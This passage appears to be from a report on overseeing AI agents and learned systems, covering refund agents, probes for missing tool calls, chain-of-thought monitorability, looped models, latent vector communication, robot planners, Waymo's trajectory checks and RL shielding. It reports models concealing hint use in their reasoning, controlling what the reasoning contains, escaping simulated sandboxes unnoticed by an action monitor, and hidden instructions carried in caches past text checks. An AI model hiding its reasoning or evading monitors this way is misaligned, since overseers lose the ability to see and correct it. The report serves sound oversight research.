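The models were thus much better at judging an action than at gathering the evidence for it. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time. The case in the last row is easy to overlook because an agent that refuses a refund without investigating triggers no payment check, and the refusal may be right.

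In a further experiment with three of the combinations, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases. The agents acted less often, but still acted in 47% to 53% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record at some point in the run. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. Surprisingly, the agents acted much less often when the person making the request said that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. The number of cases with an action then fell from 23, 20 and 23 to 6, 10 and 6.

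The weak effect of the warning is another reason to put requirements into code rather than into the agent's instructions. The shop's refund tool could block payment until the log contains a lookup of the same order, a check of the return window and a search for earlier refunds. This works with any model, whereas the shop can't force the newest Claude models to call a particular tool, because they reject requests that do so. But somebody has to write down which facts each action needs, and some facts, such as the state of the tank on arrival, can't be looked up.

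The host program also made a difference. GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of the single-action runs with one host program and in 29% with the other. But it failed to act at all in 1% of the runs with the first program and 37% with the second, so its total failure rate hardly changed. A shop that replaces the software around its model should therefore repeat its tests, even if the model stays the same.

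### Probes for the call that is missing

An agent that skips a lookup sends no request for the host program to inspect. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, looked for signs of such omissions in the activations of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. At each decision in a set of recorded agent runs, they averaged the activations for the last 32 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model's next output. They used sparse autoencoders, a type of neural network, to break these averages down into features, then trained two probes on the features. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the next call carries low, medium or high risk. Low risk mostly means reading data, medium risk means creating or changing something, and high risk covers logging in, sending messages out and running dangerous commands.

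The probe for tool need was right in 75.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. About half the steps needed a tool, so guessing would have scored a little over 50%.

The risk probe scored higher, at 90.3% and 88.5%, but a program that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%, because nearly nine in ten calls in the data were low-risk. The probe recognised 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, and it labelled about a quarter of the high-risk calls as low-risk. For most purposes, a host program can do better without looking inside the model. It receives every call before running it and can check the tool's risk rating in a table, so it would never confuse a payment with a lookup.

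Such a table cannot reveal a missing call, so the less accurate probe is more useful here. When Tatsat and Shater ran GPT-OSS on 760 recorded tasks, it failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. However, in the earlier test the same probe also flagged 225 of 966 steps that needed no tool. At that rate, a reviewer would get nearly one false alarm for every real omission. That might be acceptable if an alarm only prompts the model to recheck the step, but it would tire a human reviewer.

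It is also unclear what the probe detects. Its strongest features in GPT-OSS carry labels such as "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language", which describe the subject of a conversation more than a decision to use a tool. Setting ten of the strongest features to zero changed the probe's answer in 4 of 10 test steps. But Tatsat and Shater did not test whether this would change what the model does, so the experiment does not show how the agent decides. Probes trained directly on the activations were more accurate on the recorded runs, but Tatsat and Shater chose features because a person can inspect them. A business that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot use either kind of probe, since it has no access to the activations.

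### What a chain of thought adds

For the company that runs the model, reading the reasoning is simpler than probing for it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, called reading the reasoning a promising opportunity that might prove fragile. Monitorability is roughly how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts actions, outputs and other evidence as well as written reasoning. The overseer is often a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning, tool calls, or both.

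At the end of 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compared these sources and found that, in almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. A developer could therefore use more computing power to improve monitorability, by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and reaches about the same ability. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitoring improved further when the researchers asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies.

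These results depend on the model writing down what matters. A chain of thought is readable and comes before the action, so monitoring it can in principle prevent harm. It is harder to ensure that the chain of thought is complete, because a model can do part of its reasoning in its activations and could also leave things out on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented deliberate omission as a minor concern for the time being, since the leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning.

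By the end of the year, it had become a more serious possibility that models would do without written reasoning or control what it contains. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported how each stage of development affects these two abilities. Models can do more without written reasoning if they have lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text better after their initial training, or if they have certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what the reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*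 (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same link with perplexity. This link is awkward for developers because lowering perplexity is a main aim of initial training.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) comes to a similar conclusion from tests of models before their release. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Mathematics problems are a rough guide to other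 work, but few refund decisions would take a member of staff 40 minutes, so a model like this may be able to make them without writing down its reasoning.

The evidence on deliberate omission is more limited. AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models omit content in ordinary use.

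Actions have become harder to judge as well. In another AISI test, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, but the result still means that a developer who loses the written reasoning can't count on an action monitor to make up for it. A limit in a tool's own code, by contrast, does not have to recognise what the agent is trying to do.

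### Looped models

Looping is one of the suspected architectural changes. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped model passes it through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Ouro, for example, has 48 layers and runs them four times by default, which gives it an effective depth of 192. GPT-6 Astra reportedly works in a similar way, and some researchers have suggested that this is why it can do so much without written reasoning.

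Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the idea on small open models. They gave the models questions with a hint, such as a user's correct guess. A monitor then read the reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged that the answer relied on the hint. In the stress tests, the researchers also told the models to keep their use of the hint out of their reasoning.

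Some correct answers would have been correct without the hint, so it would be unfair to expect the monitor to flag all of them. Let p₁ be the share of answers that are correct with the hint and p₀ the share that are correct without it. At least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the correct answers with the hint are then due to it. The score is the share of these correct answers that the monitor flags, divided by this minimum and capped at 1. For example, if a model gets a question right 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it, the hint accounts for at least half of the correct answers. A monitor that flags 40% of the correct answers scores 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

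Wang and colleagues ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. In one stress test, the scores of the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, fell sharply on three of the eight tasks:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. The reasoning text did not get systematically shorter, so its length does not explain the declines, and neither does a loss of ability. In Wang and colleagues' printed examples, the model with four loops refers to the user's guess throughout. With six, it treats the guess as a check on its own work, and with eight, it gives the same answer without mentioning the guess.

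They also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. In the same stress test, it averaged 78.8%, while the ordinary models scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. A looped design is therefore not enough to make a model hard to monitor. This comparison is less controlled than the one within the Ouro family, because the seven models also differ in their training data and methods. The study left out tasks involving tools or programming because they were too hard for the available looped models, so it provides little direct evidence about agents. The results also don't settle how looping affects a model as large as GPT-6 Astra.

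### Measuring and training for monitorability

Several things can go wrong with written reasoning, and a single score may hide which one did. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into a chain of five conditions, all of which must hold, and proposes an indicator for each. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which a weak monitor can fail to do even if the reasoning contains everything it needs. When several indicators give warnings at once, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first broke down, much as failure attribution looks for the earliest decisive step in a run.

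Developers can also try to train models to be easier to monitor. Rewarding a model whenever a monitor approves of its reasoning could teach it to write whatever wins approval. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) avoids using a monitor in training and instead adds a stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, in the sense of mutual information, the quantity I in the data-processing inequality. The method, which needs no labels, improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example through training that compressed it or rewarded getting past a monitor. In models without such damage, it made monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe responses. However, the reward does not require the reasoning to be complete. A refund agent that writes "the customer qualifies, so I will pay 340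 dollars" has predicted its next action perfectly without explaining why it decided that the customer qualifies.

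## What is lost when components exchange vectors instead of words?

A language agent's written reasoning may be incomplete, but anyone who has the text can read it. In some newer systems, one component instructs another by passing a vector that only the receiver can use, so there is no text to read at that point. Robots from two companies offer a good comparison because both divide the work between a slow planner and a fast controller but connect the two differently. Both components are learned networks, so strictly speaking these are compound systems rather than hybrids, but the interface between planner and controller raises the same problem.

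### One robot planner sends a vector, another sends a sentence

*Helix* describes the control system of a humanoid robot made by the company Figure. A person gives the robot a command in ordinary language, such as "Pick up the desert item" when a toy cactus is on the table. The planner, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, takes in the command, a camera image and the positions of the wrists and fingers. It condenses whatever matters for the task into one vector, 7 to 9 times a second. The controller, a network with 80 million parameters, combines the latest vector with its own view of the scene and sets target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

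Nobody assigned a meaning to the numbers in the vector. Figure trained both networks together on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely, and this training adjusted the planner by passing errors in the final movements back through the vector. Even if researchers worked out what some of the numbers stand for, further training could change their meanings, as it can with jointly trained concept scores.

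At 8 vectors a second, the controller uses each vector for 125 milliseconds and produces 25 sets of targets from it. A person cannot check a vector before the next one replaces it. A program could work fast enough, but it would need some way to tell a good vector from a bad one.

The check would also have to work with a controller that doesn't wait for new vectors. The planner writes its vector to shared memory, and the controller uses whatever is there. If the check runs alongside the controller, up to 25 sets of targets go out before it finishes. If the check holds each vector until it is approved, the controller works from older information. Figure trained the system with a delay that matches the planner's normal one, so engineers who added a slow check would probably have to retrain it with a longer delay.

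The data on either side of the vector is readable. The command is plain text, and the controller's targets are typed values, so a program could reject a wrist movement that is too fast. Helix also outputs an estimate of what percentage of the task is complete. But an overseer couldn't learn from any of this, before the hand starts to move, that the planner has mistaken a glass for the cactus.

In Google DeepMind's robots, the planner sends instructions to the action model in words. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of packing a suitcase for a trip to London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends the action model an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks this into steps that each take a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. Before the robot moves, the model can also write out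 the smaller motions within each step, such as moving the gripper to the left.

If one of these steps takes three seconds, Helix would produce about 24 vectors and 600 sets of targets in the same time. An overseer of the Gemini system can read the planner's instruction, compare it with a list of items the robot may handle, or edit it to say "wool coat" instead of "rain jacket". The final stage is still not in words, though, because a network turns "move the gripper to the left" into motor commands. Robots made more progress on multi-step tasks, on average, when the action model wrote out its steps first, so the writing affects the movement, but this doesn't show that the arm follows every sentence.

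### Both product lines in late 2026

Figure kept the vector in its next version. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the planner still sends latent goals to the controller, which now moves the whole body. A third network below the controller keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. If the planner still sends about 8 vectors a second, each vector influences about 125 sets of motor commands.

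The new network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code that engineers could read. Conventional robots use separate controllers for walking and grasping, and switch between named states such as walk, stop, reach and grasp. A log of those states is easy to follow, but Figure considers the handoffs between them slow and brittle. Its robot, which has no such handoffs, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without human help in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions.

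Helix 2.5 followed in September. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that Figure tested it in 30 homes it had never encountered, and that pretraining on a large new dataset raised its success rate from 9% to 56% with the architecture unchanged. In one demonstration, the robot failed to grasp an object and tried again from another angle. If Helix 2.5 still uses a vector, someone watching could not tell whether the planner had noticed the failure or the controller had adjusted its reach.

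Google DeepMind has released two new generations of its action model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced whole-body control in July, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented a more dexterous and reliable version in November. The planner released in July matters more for oversight. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare action models and navigation programs as tools, which the planner then calls. An overseer can therefore attach checks to these calls, as the shop can with its refund tool.

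Hansen and Xu tested the planner with a real action model, a simulated one and a person operating the robot remotely. A person can follow an instruction to fetch a snack but couldn't operate a robot from a Helix vector. Figure says separating the planner from the controller lets it improve each independently. However, the controller has learned to respond to one planner's vectors, so a replacement planner would have to learn to produce vectors the controller can use.

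Words can also be wrong. When Hansen and Xu had the new planner sort video frames into five levels of task progress, it chose the right level 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. A planner with this accuracy may well report in clear English that a light bulb is tight when it is still loose.

### What one language model can send another

Language-model agents usually pass text to each other, but they can also pass on parts of their internal state. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, reviews 18 works on such latent communication, published up to mid-July 2026. Most of them send one of three things:

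- Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens when they enter a model.
- Hidden states are the vectors that a layer of the model passes to the next layer.
- A KV cache, short for key-value cache, holds two sets of vectors for every token and layer. When a model writes its next token, it compares that token's needs with the stored keys and draws information from the matching values.

The receiver can add the sender's hidden states to its own or place the sender's embeddings beside its prompt. With a KV cache, it usually puts the sender's cache in front of its own and continues as if it had read the material itself. Suppose one copy of a model reads the coffee-machine customer's message and a second copy decides on the refund. If the first copy passes on text, the second receives whatever the first wrote about the message, whereas a cache lets it draw on stored traces of every word the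 customer wrote, including the remark about buying the machine second-hand.

Latent communication should lose less information than a short text. Liu calculates that a token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the advantage of vectors, since a message of 300 tokens could carry nearly 5,000 bits, and much of what a hidden state contains may be useless to the receiver. Liu acknowledges that a smaller message sometimes works better than a larger one.

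Latent communication can also be faster, because the sender doesn't have to write a message token by token and the receiver doesn't have to process it again. Liu gives the condition for saving time as:

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject

S is the size of the message and B is the speed of the connection. The other terms on the right are the times needed to set up the transfer, convert the vectors for a different model and insert them. A 150-megabyte cache takes 0.15 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabyte per second. On a single chip the transfer may take almost no time, but between distant computers sending a short text could be quicker. Liu warns against ranking the speed gains reported in different papers, because the papers use different hardware and measure delay differently.

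In LatentMAS, one of the best-known systems, copies of one model work in sequence and each passes its KV cache to the next. The LatentMAS paper reports an average gain of 2.8% over an equivalent text-based system across nine benchmarks, and attributes the gain to the "latent thoughts" in the cache.

### Swapping one question's cache for another's

A better score does not show that the receiver used the sender's reasoning about the question. Any well-formed cache might help, for example by prompting the right answer format. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by shuffling the caches within a batch, so that the receiver got the same set of caches but each was paired with the wrong question. If the content specific to each question matters, accuracy should fall.

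They began with questions the receiver could not answer alone. The sender saw four invented facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which of four names went with a given word. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, over three runs of 500 questions:

| What the receiver got | Correct |
|---|---|
| The cache for this question | 100% |
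| The facts as text | 100% |
| A cache with irrelevant facts | 24% |
| Another question's cache | 11% |
| A cache filled with zeros | 2% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%. The receiver did worse than that with another question's cache because it often used the wrong facts. About 64% of its answers were correct for the question the cache came from, so it was clearly reading facts from the cache. Four other models showed the same pattern, although one, Mistral-Nemo-12B, reached only about 85% with the right cache. When the researchers put the facts into short paragraphs of prose, Qwen3-8B again answered every question correctly.

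They then tested ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver sees the whole question and can solve it without help. These were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams). The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs of 500 questions.

| Model and test | No cache | Zeros | Another question's cache | The right cache |
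|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2 | 60.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 |

The last two columns are nearly the same in every row. The largest difference is 1.5 points, for the smaller model on GSM8K. For these five combinations and two more with a 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers showed statistically that having the right cache adds less than 2.8 points, the gain that LatentMAS reports. For Mistral-Nemo-12B they found no advantage, but the results varied too much to rule out a gain of that size.

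On MedQA, the right question's cache raised accuracy by 11 points, but a cache from any question gave 10.6 of those points. Part of the gain came from formatting, since the scoring program could not read 554 of 2,500 answers without a cache, compared with 34 with the right cache. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right about 82% of the time without a cache and 76% with the right one, although the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions. On ARC-Challenge, the smaller model would have done better without a cache.

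Cheng and colleagues also gave the invented-facts test to two other systems. KVComm sends the cache for only some layers, here 11 of 36. The receiver answered 32% of the questions correctly with the right cache and 23% with another question's, so some content was transferred. C2C connects two different models through a small trained network that converts one model's cache for the other. Its figures were 23.0% and 22.7%, and the researchers detected no transfer of the facts. They tested a single released version of each system, and most of C2C's published results use a much smaller receiver, so this does not mean C2C's reported gains are false.

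*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), a smaller audit of LatentMAS, reached partly different results. It also replaced each message with one from another question, using between 40 and 100 questions per test. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, another question's message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points compared with no message, and using the correct message instead recovered 5.2 of those points. The net loss of one point makes the messages look as if they did almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues' figures for the same model and test show a weaker pattern, with a loss of 3.1 points and a recovery of 1.5.

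In Zhang and Emu's audit, messages raised the same model's accuracy by 15 points on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, and 6.7 of those points came from the messages having the right content. The test had only 60 questions, so the content's true contribution could be anywhere from 0.4 to 12.5 points. Still, this result is a reason not to extend Cheng and colleagues' result to problems that are difficult for the receiver.

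Even when a message's content is useful, it may not have to come from a second agent. Zhang and Emu let the receiver produce its own message with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did about as well with its own message as with the sender's.

### Testing a channel that nobody can read

An overseer can tell by reading a text message whether it is irrelevant or about the wrong question. With a latent channel, finding this out takes hundreds of controlled runs, and the answer depends on which comparison is chosen. Switching the channel off can mislead. In C2C, replacing the cache with zeros reduced accuracy from 23% to 6%, which suggests that the receiver depends on the message, but swapping the cache for a different one showed no sign that the receiver depended on the facts in the message.

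The choice of task matters just as much. A developer who ran the swap test only on GSM8K might conclude that LatentMAS's caches carry nothing important, yet the same channel transmitted invented facts perfectly when the receiver had a use for them. If one refund agent's cache contained a customer's bank details, or an instruction hidden in the customer's message, benchmark scores would not reveal it. A safety audit needs tasks in which the sender has information the receiver lacks, because those are the tasks in which a hidden message can change the outcome.

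The swap test is a form of activation patching applied to the boundary between two models, and engineers could also use it on robots. They could store the Helix vector from a command to pick up a cup, play it back during a command to pick up a spoon, and see which object the hand goes to. This would show how much the controller relies on the vector versus its own cameras. But the test shows only that the vector's content has an effect on average over many trials, so an overseer could not use it to learn what a particular vector means while the robot is moving.

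### When the loss is worth it

Liu recommends latent communication when the agents are closely connected, share compatible models, exchange only intermediate results and have little time. Helix meets all of these conditions, and sentences are poorly suited to controlling a robot hand's grip. The case for latent communication is weaker when two language models are deciding on a refund, because an extra second of delay is acceptable.

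The argument about lost information is also weaker than it appears from the bit counts, because the shop could send the customer's original message along with any summary, as in the refund pipeline. Vectors have a clearer advantage for information that was never in the input, such as how close the sender came to a different answer. A sentence can express this too ("probably genuine, but the photograph is unclear"), but only if the sender includes it and gets it right. A model's text may omit or misstate what influenced its decision, as monitoring of written reasoning has shown.

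An overseer can compare an inaccurate sentence with the facts. If the first refund agent writes that the machine is 12 days old, a program can look up the order and correct the number. A program can't correct a cache this way, because nobody knows which of its numbers to change. A company can log every vector, but replaying one requires the exact model that was trained to use it, whereas people can still read an old robot's written instructions after the company has replaced both planner and controller.

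Latent channels are also harder to secure. Liu describes them as opaque interfaces with high privileges, and cites work by Luís Brito and Carlos Baquero showing that checks on the visible text can miss tampering with a cache. Integrity checks can detect the tampering, but they don't help if the sender's cache was harmful to begin with.

### Reading latent messages and mixing them with text

Some designs combine words and vectors. Liu suggests that agents send a short readable statement with the vectors, bound together so that neither can be exchanged without the other. A cryptographic fingerprint can prove that the cache arrived unchanged, but not that the statement describes it. The first refund agent could write "cracked tank, 340 dollars" and send a cache that also contains the customer's hidden instruction to approve every request. The log would look fine, but the second agent would still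 receive the instruction.

One experiment suggests that readable text can strongly influence the receiver's answers. Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver the right facts as text and the wrong facts in a cache, and it answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. But the questions were easy, the text contained the complete answer to each one, and nobody had designed the cache to mislead.

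CIPHER, one of the systems in Liu's review, sends something between words and vectors. Normally a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one token. CIPHER instead sends an average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If the model gives "approve" 70% and "refer" 30%, the receiver gets a mixture of both embeddings in those proportions. An overseer who logs the probabilities can read that mixture, and learns more from it than from the single word "approve". A long message in this form would be tedious for a person to read, but a program could pick out the places where the probability was split between tokens. But these embeddings carry less information than hidden states or caches, and none about the sender's earlier computation.

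A probe can look for one chosen property in richer messages. Zhang and Emu's audit includes such a measure, which estimates how much a message reveals about whether the sender's own answer was correct. As with any probe, a high reading does not prove that the receiver uses the information.

The receiving model might be a more flexible reader. In the invented-facts test, four of the five models answered questions about the contents of a cache with at most two mistakes in 500. An overseer could copy a cache on its way between two refund agents, give the copy to a separate instance of the receiver, and ask whether the customer mentioned where the machine came from. This would work only where the receiver can extract the content, which it could not in C2C. The overseer would also have to know what to ask, and would need to check the answers against the customer's message because they come from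 a language model.

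## Can a tightly coupled system be given places to check it?

When components are trained jointly and exchange vectors, an overseer can read little of what passes between them, but developers can add other places to check the system. They can have the networks output named objects alongside their vectors, put a rule-based filter between the system and the world, or build named checkpoints into the computation. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses named objects and a filter in cars that carry paying passengers.

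### Named objects beside the vectors

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described the model behind the company's cars. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lanes are physically clear. Both networks feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, the paths the car could follow. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks with the same structure to imitate it.

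The networks in Waymo's model exchange vectors, and training signals pass through all of them, much as in Figure's Helix. But the model also outputs objects, their attributes, and elements of the road. Waymo uses these outputs to run simulations, score the car's driving during training, and check safety while the car is moving. A separate layer in the car then verifies the trajectories the networks propose.

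Suppose a car brakes at a crossing, and its list of objects includes a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. If the decoder works from the list, the pedestrian's entry explains the braking, and deleting it would make the car drive on. If the decoder works only from the vectors, the car would brake even with the entry deleted. The list would then be like the concepts output by a network that predicts concepts and answers side by side, where correcting a concept doesn't change the answer.

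Waymo's description suggests something in between, because both objects and vectors are available to later stages. Deleting the pedestrian might have some effect, or the vectors might still carry enough information about her to stop the car. Engineers could find out by adding and deleting objects in thousands of simulated scenes and recording how the trajectory changes. Waymo reports no such test, so an overseer does not yet have good grounds to treat the listed objects as the reasons for a manoeuvre.

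Checking the trajectory requires much less, because a program can do it without information about why the decoder chose the path. The program can calculate whether the car can brake that hard, whether the path runs through a red light, and whether it comes too close to a listed object. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described the company's checking layer as an independent, AI-based system that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws. The layer also uses reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". A learned judgement about collision risk needs separate testing because it is harder to inspect than a fixed braking limit.

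It is also unclear how independent the layer is. If the sensor network overlooks a pedestrian, she may be missing from both the vectors and the list of objects, and a path through her would look clear. According to Waymo's December description, the decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them, so at least some of the layer's information seems to come from the system it checks. Waymo does not say whether the layer interprets the raw sensor data separately.

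Waymo reports that, over more than 100 million miles, its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is good evidence that the whole system is safe, but it doesn't show how much the layer that rejects trajectories contributes. To show that, Waymo would have to publish how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how many of the rejections were necessary, and what the car does next, since a rejection helps only if there is still time for a safe alternative.

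### The case for one network from sensors to steering

Some developers train a single network to turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among them.

Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driking* reports the reasoning of Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software. In his design, training signals run from the car's controls back to its sensor inputs, so every part of the network learns what matters for driving. He gives the example of choosing between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane would give the wrong answer for a large puddle on a clear road, and a rule with exceptions would have to specify how large the puddle must be and how far ahead the road must be clear. A network can instead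 learn such trade-offs from the way people drive. Code that decides whether an animal at the roadside is about to cross is similarly hard to write.

The Tempe crash supports part of this argument, because the car's hand-designed categories did not allow for a person crossing outside a crosswalk. Tesla has also built tools to make its network easier to interpret, including one that reconstructs the scene around the car in 3D. Like Waymo's objects, a reconstruction can show what the network has detected without showing that the steering depends on it.

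Wayve, a London company that licenses its system to carmakers, makes a related argument about safety. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted, whereas human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious. But Wayve's network also produces a safety map of the traffic and identifies safe paths, Shirouzu reports in the same July 2026 article. Waymo uses end-to-end training and has given up most of its small specialised modules, which it now calls "modular spaghetti". The companies therefore disagree more about whether a separate check should be able to overrule the network than about how to train it.

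Brittleness is a bigger problem for rules that choose a manoeuvre than for rules that veto one, because rules that choose need an answer for every situation, while a filter only has to recognise unacceptable ones. Filters can still be too rigid. A strict ban on crossing a solid line could trap a car behind the burning vehicle in Waymo's example. A learned checker might let the car cross, but it would be harder to inspect.

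Waymo told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at its operating scale. Axios gives no figures for the comparison and notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's head start. Wayve has a commercial interest too. Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system in a van, calls it the "most advanced" but has trouble seeing how it makes decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters he would not call either technology safer.

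### A shield for a water tank

Waymo has not published the rules its layer uses to reject a trajectory. Shielding, a technique from reinforcement learning, provides a filter whose rules and guarantee are explicit. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. An agent that learns which actions are dangerous by trying them will do some damage in the process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore places a rule-based component, the shield, in the loop between the agent and its environment.

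Their simplest example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear.

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the agent tries to open the valve. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow this, because the tank would then hold at most 97 litres. But the valve would have to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 101. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of maximum inflow from there give 99. Similarly, it blocks closing the valve until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3.

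An algorithm works out these limits before the agent starts. It treats the tank's behaviour as an opponent in a game. The opponent chooses any inflow and outflow within the stated ranges, the controller chooses the valve setting, and the controller loses if it breaks a rule. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can ensure it never loses, and the shield allows exactly the actions certain to lead to such a state. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

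Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent then never breaks the rules, during training or afterwards, however badly it has learned. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation under the model of the environment. Neither proof depends on how the agent works, so an engineer can replace the agent with a larger or more opaque one and keep the guarantee.

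In a simulated driving task, an agent without a shield still hit walls at the end of training, while one with a shield never did and learned faster. In the tank task, both kinds of agent found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

The shield can go before or after the agent. If it goes before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. If it goes after, it replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses. The later position is more useful for monitoring, because a log of the replacements shows how often the agent would have broken a rule. The earlier position provides no such record, because the agent can only choose from safe actions.

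A shield that corrects the agent has to stay in place after training. If the agent gets the normal reward whenever the shield corrects it, training doesn't discourage it from choosing unsafe actions. Penalising those choices teaches it to avoid some of them, but doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them all. If an operator saw years of safe behaviour and then removed the shield to save computing time, the agent could start taking unsafe actions that the shield had been correcting.

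The guarantee also requires a model that covers everything the environment can do, though the model can be coarse. If a pipe burst and drained 3 litres a second, the tank could run dry even with the shield working as designed. When the shield is constructed, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller, because the guarantee does not cover it. However, an observation that contradicts the model shows that the model is wrong, and engineers could use it to trigger an alarm.

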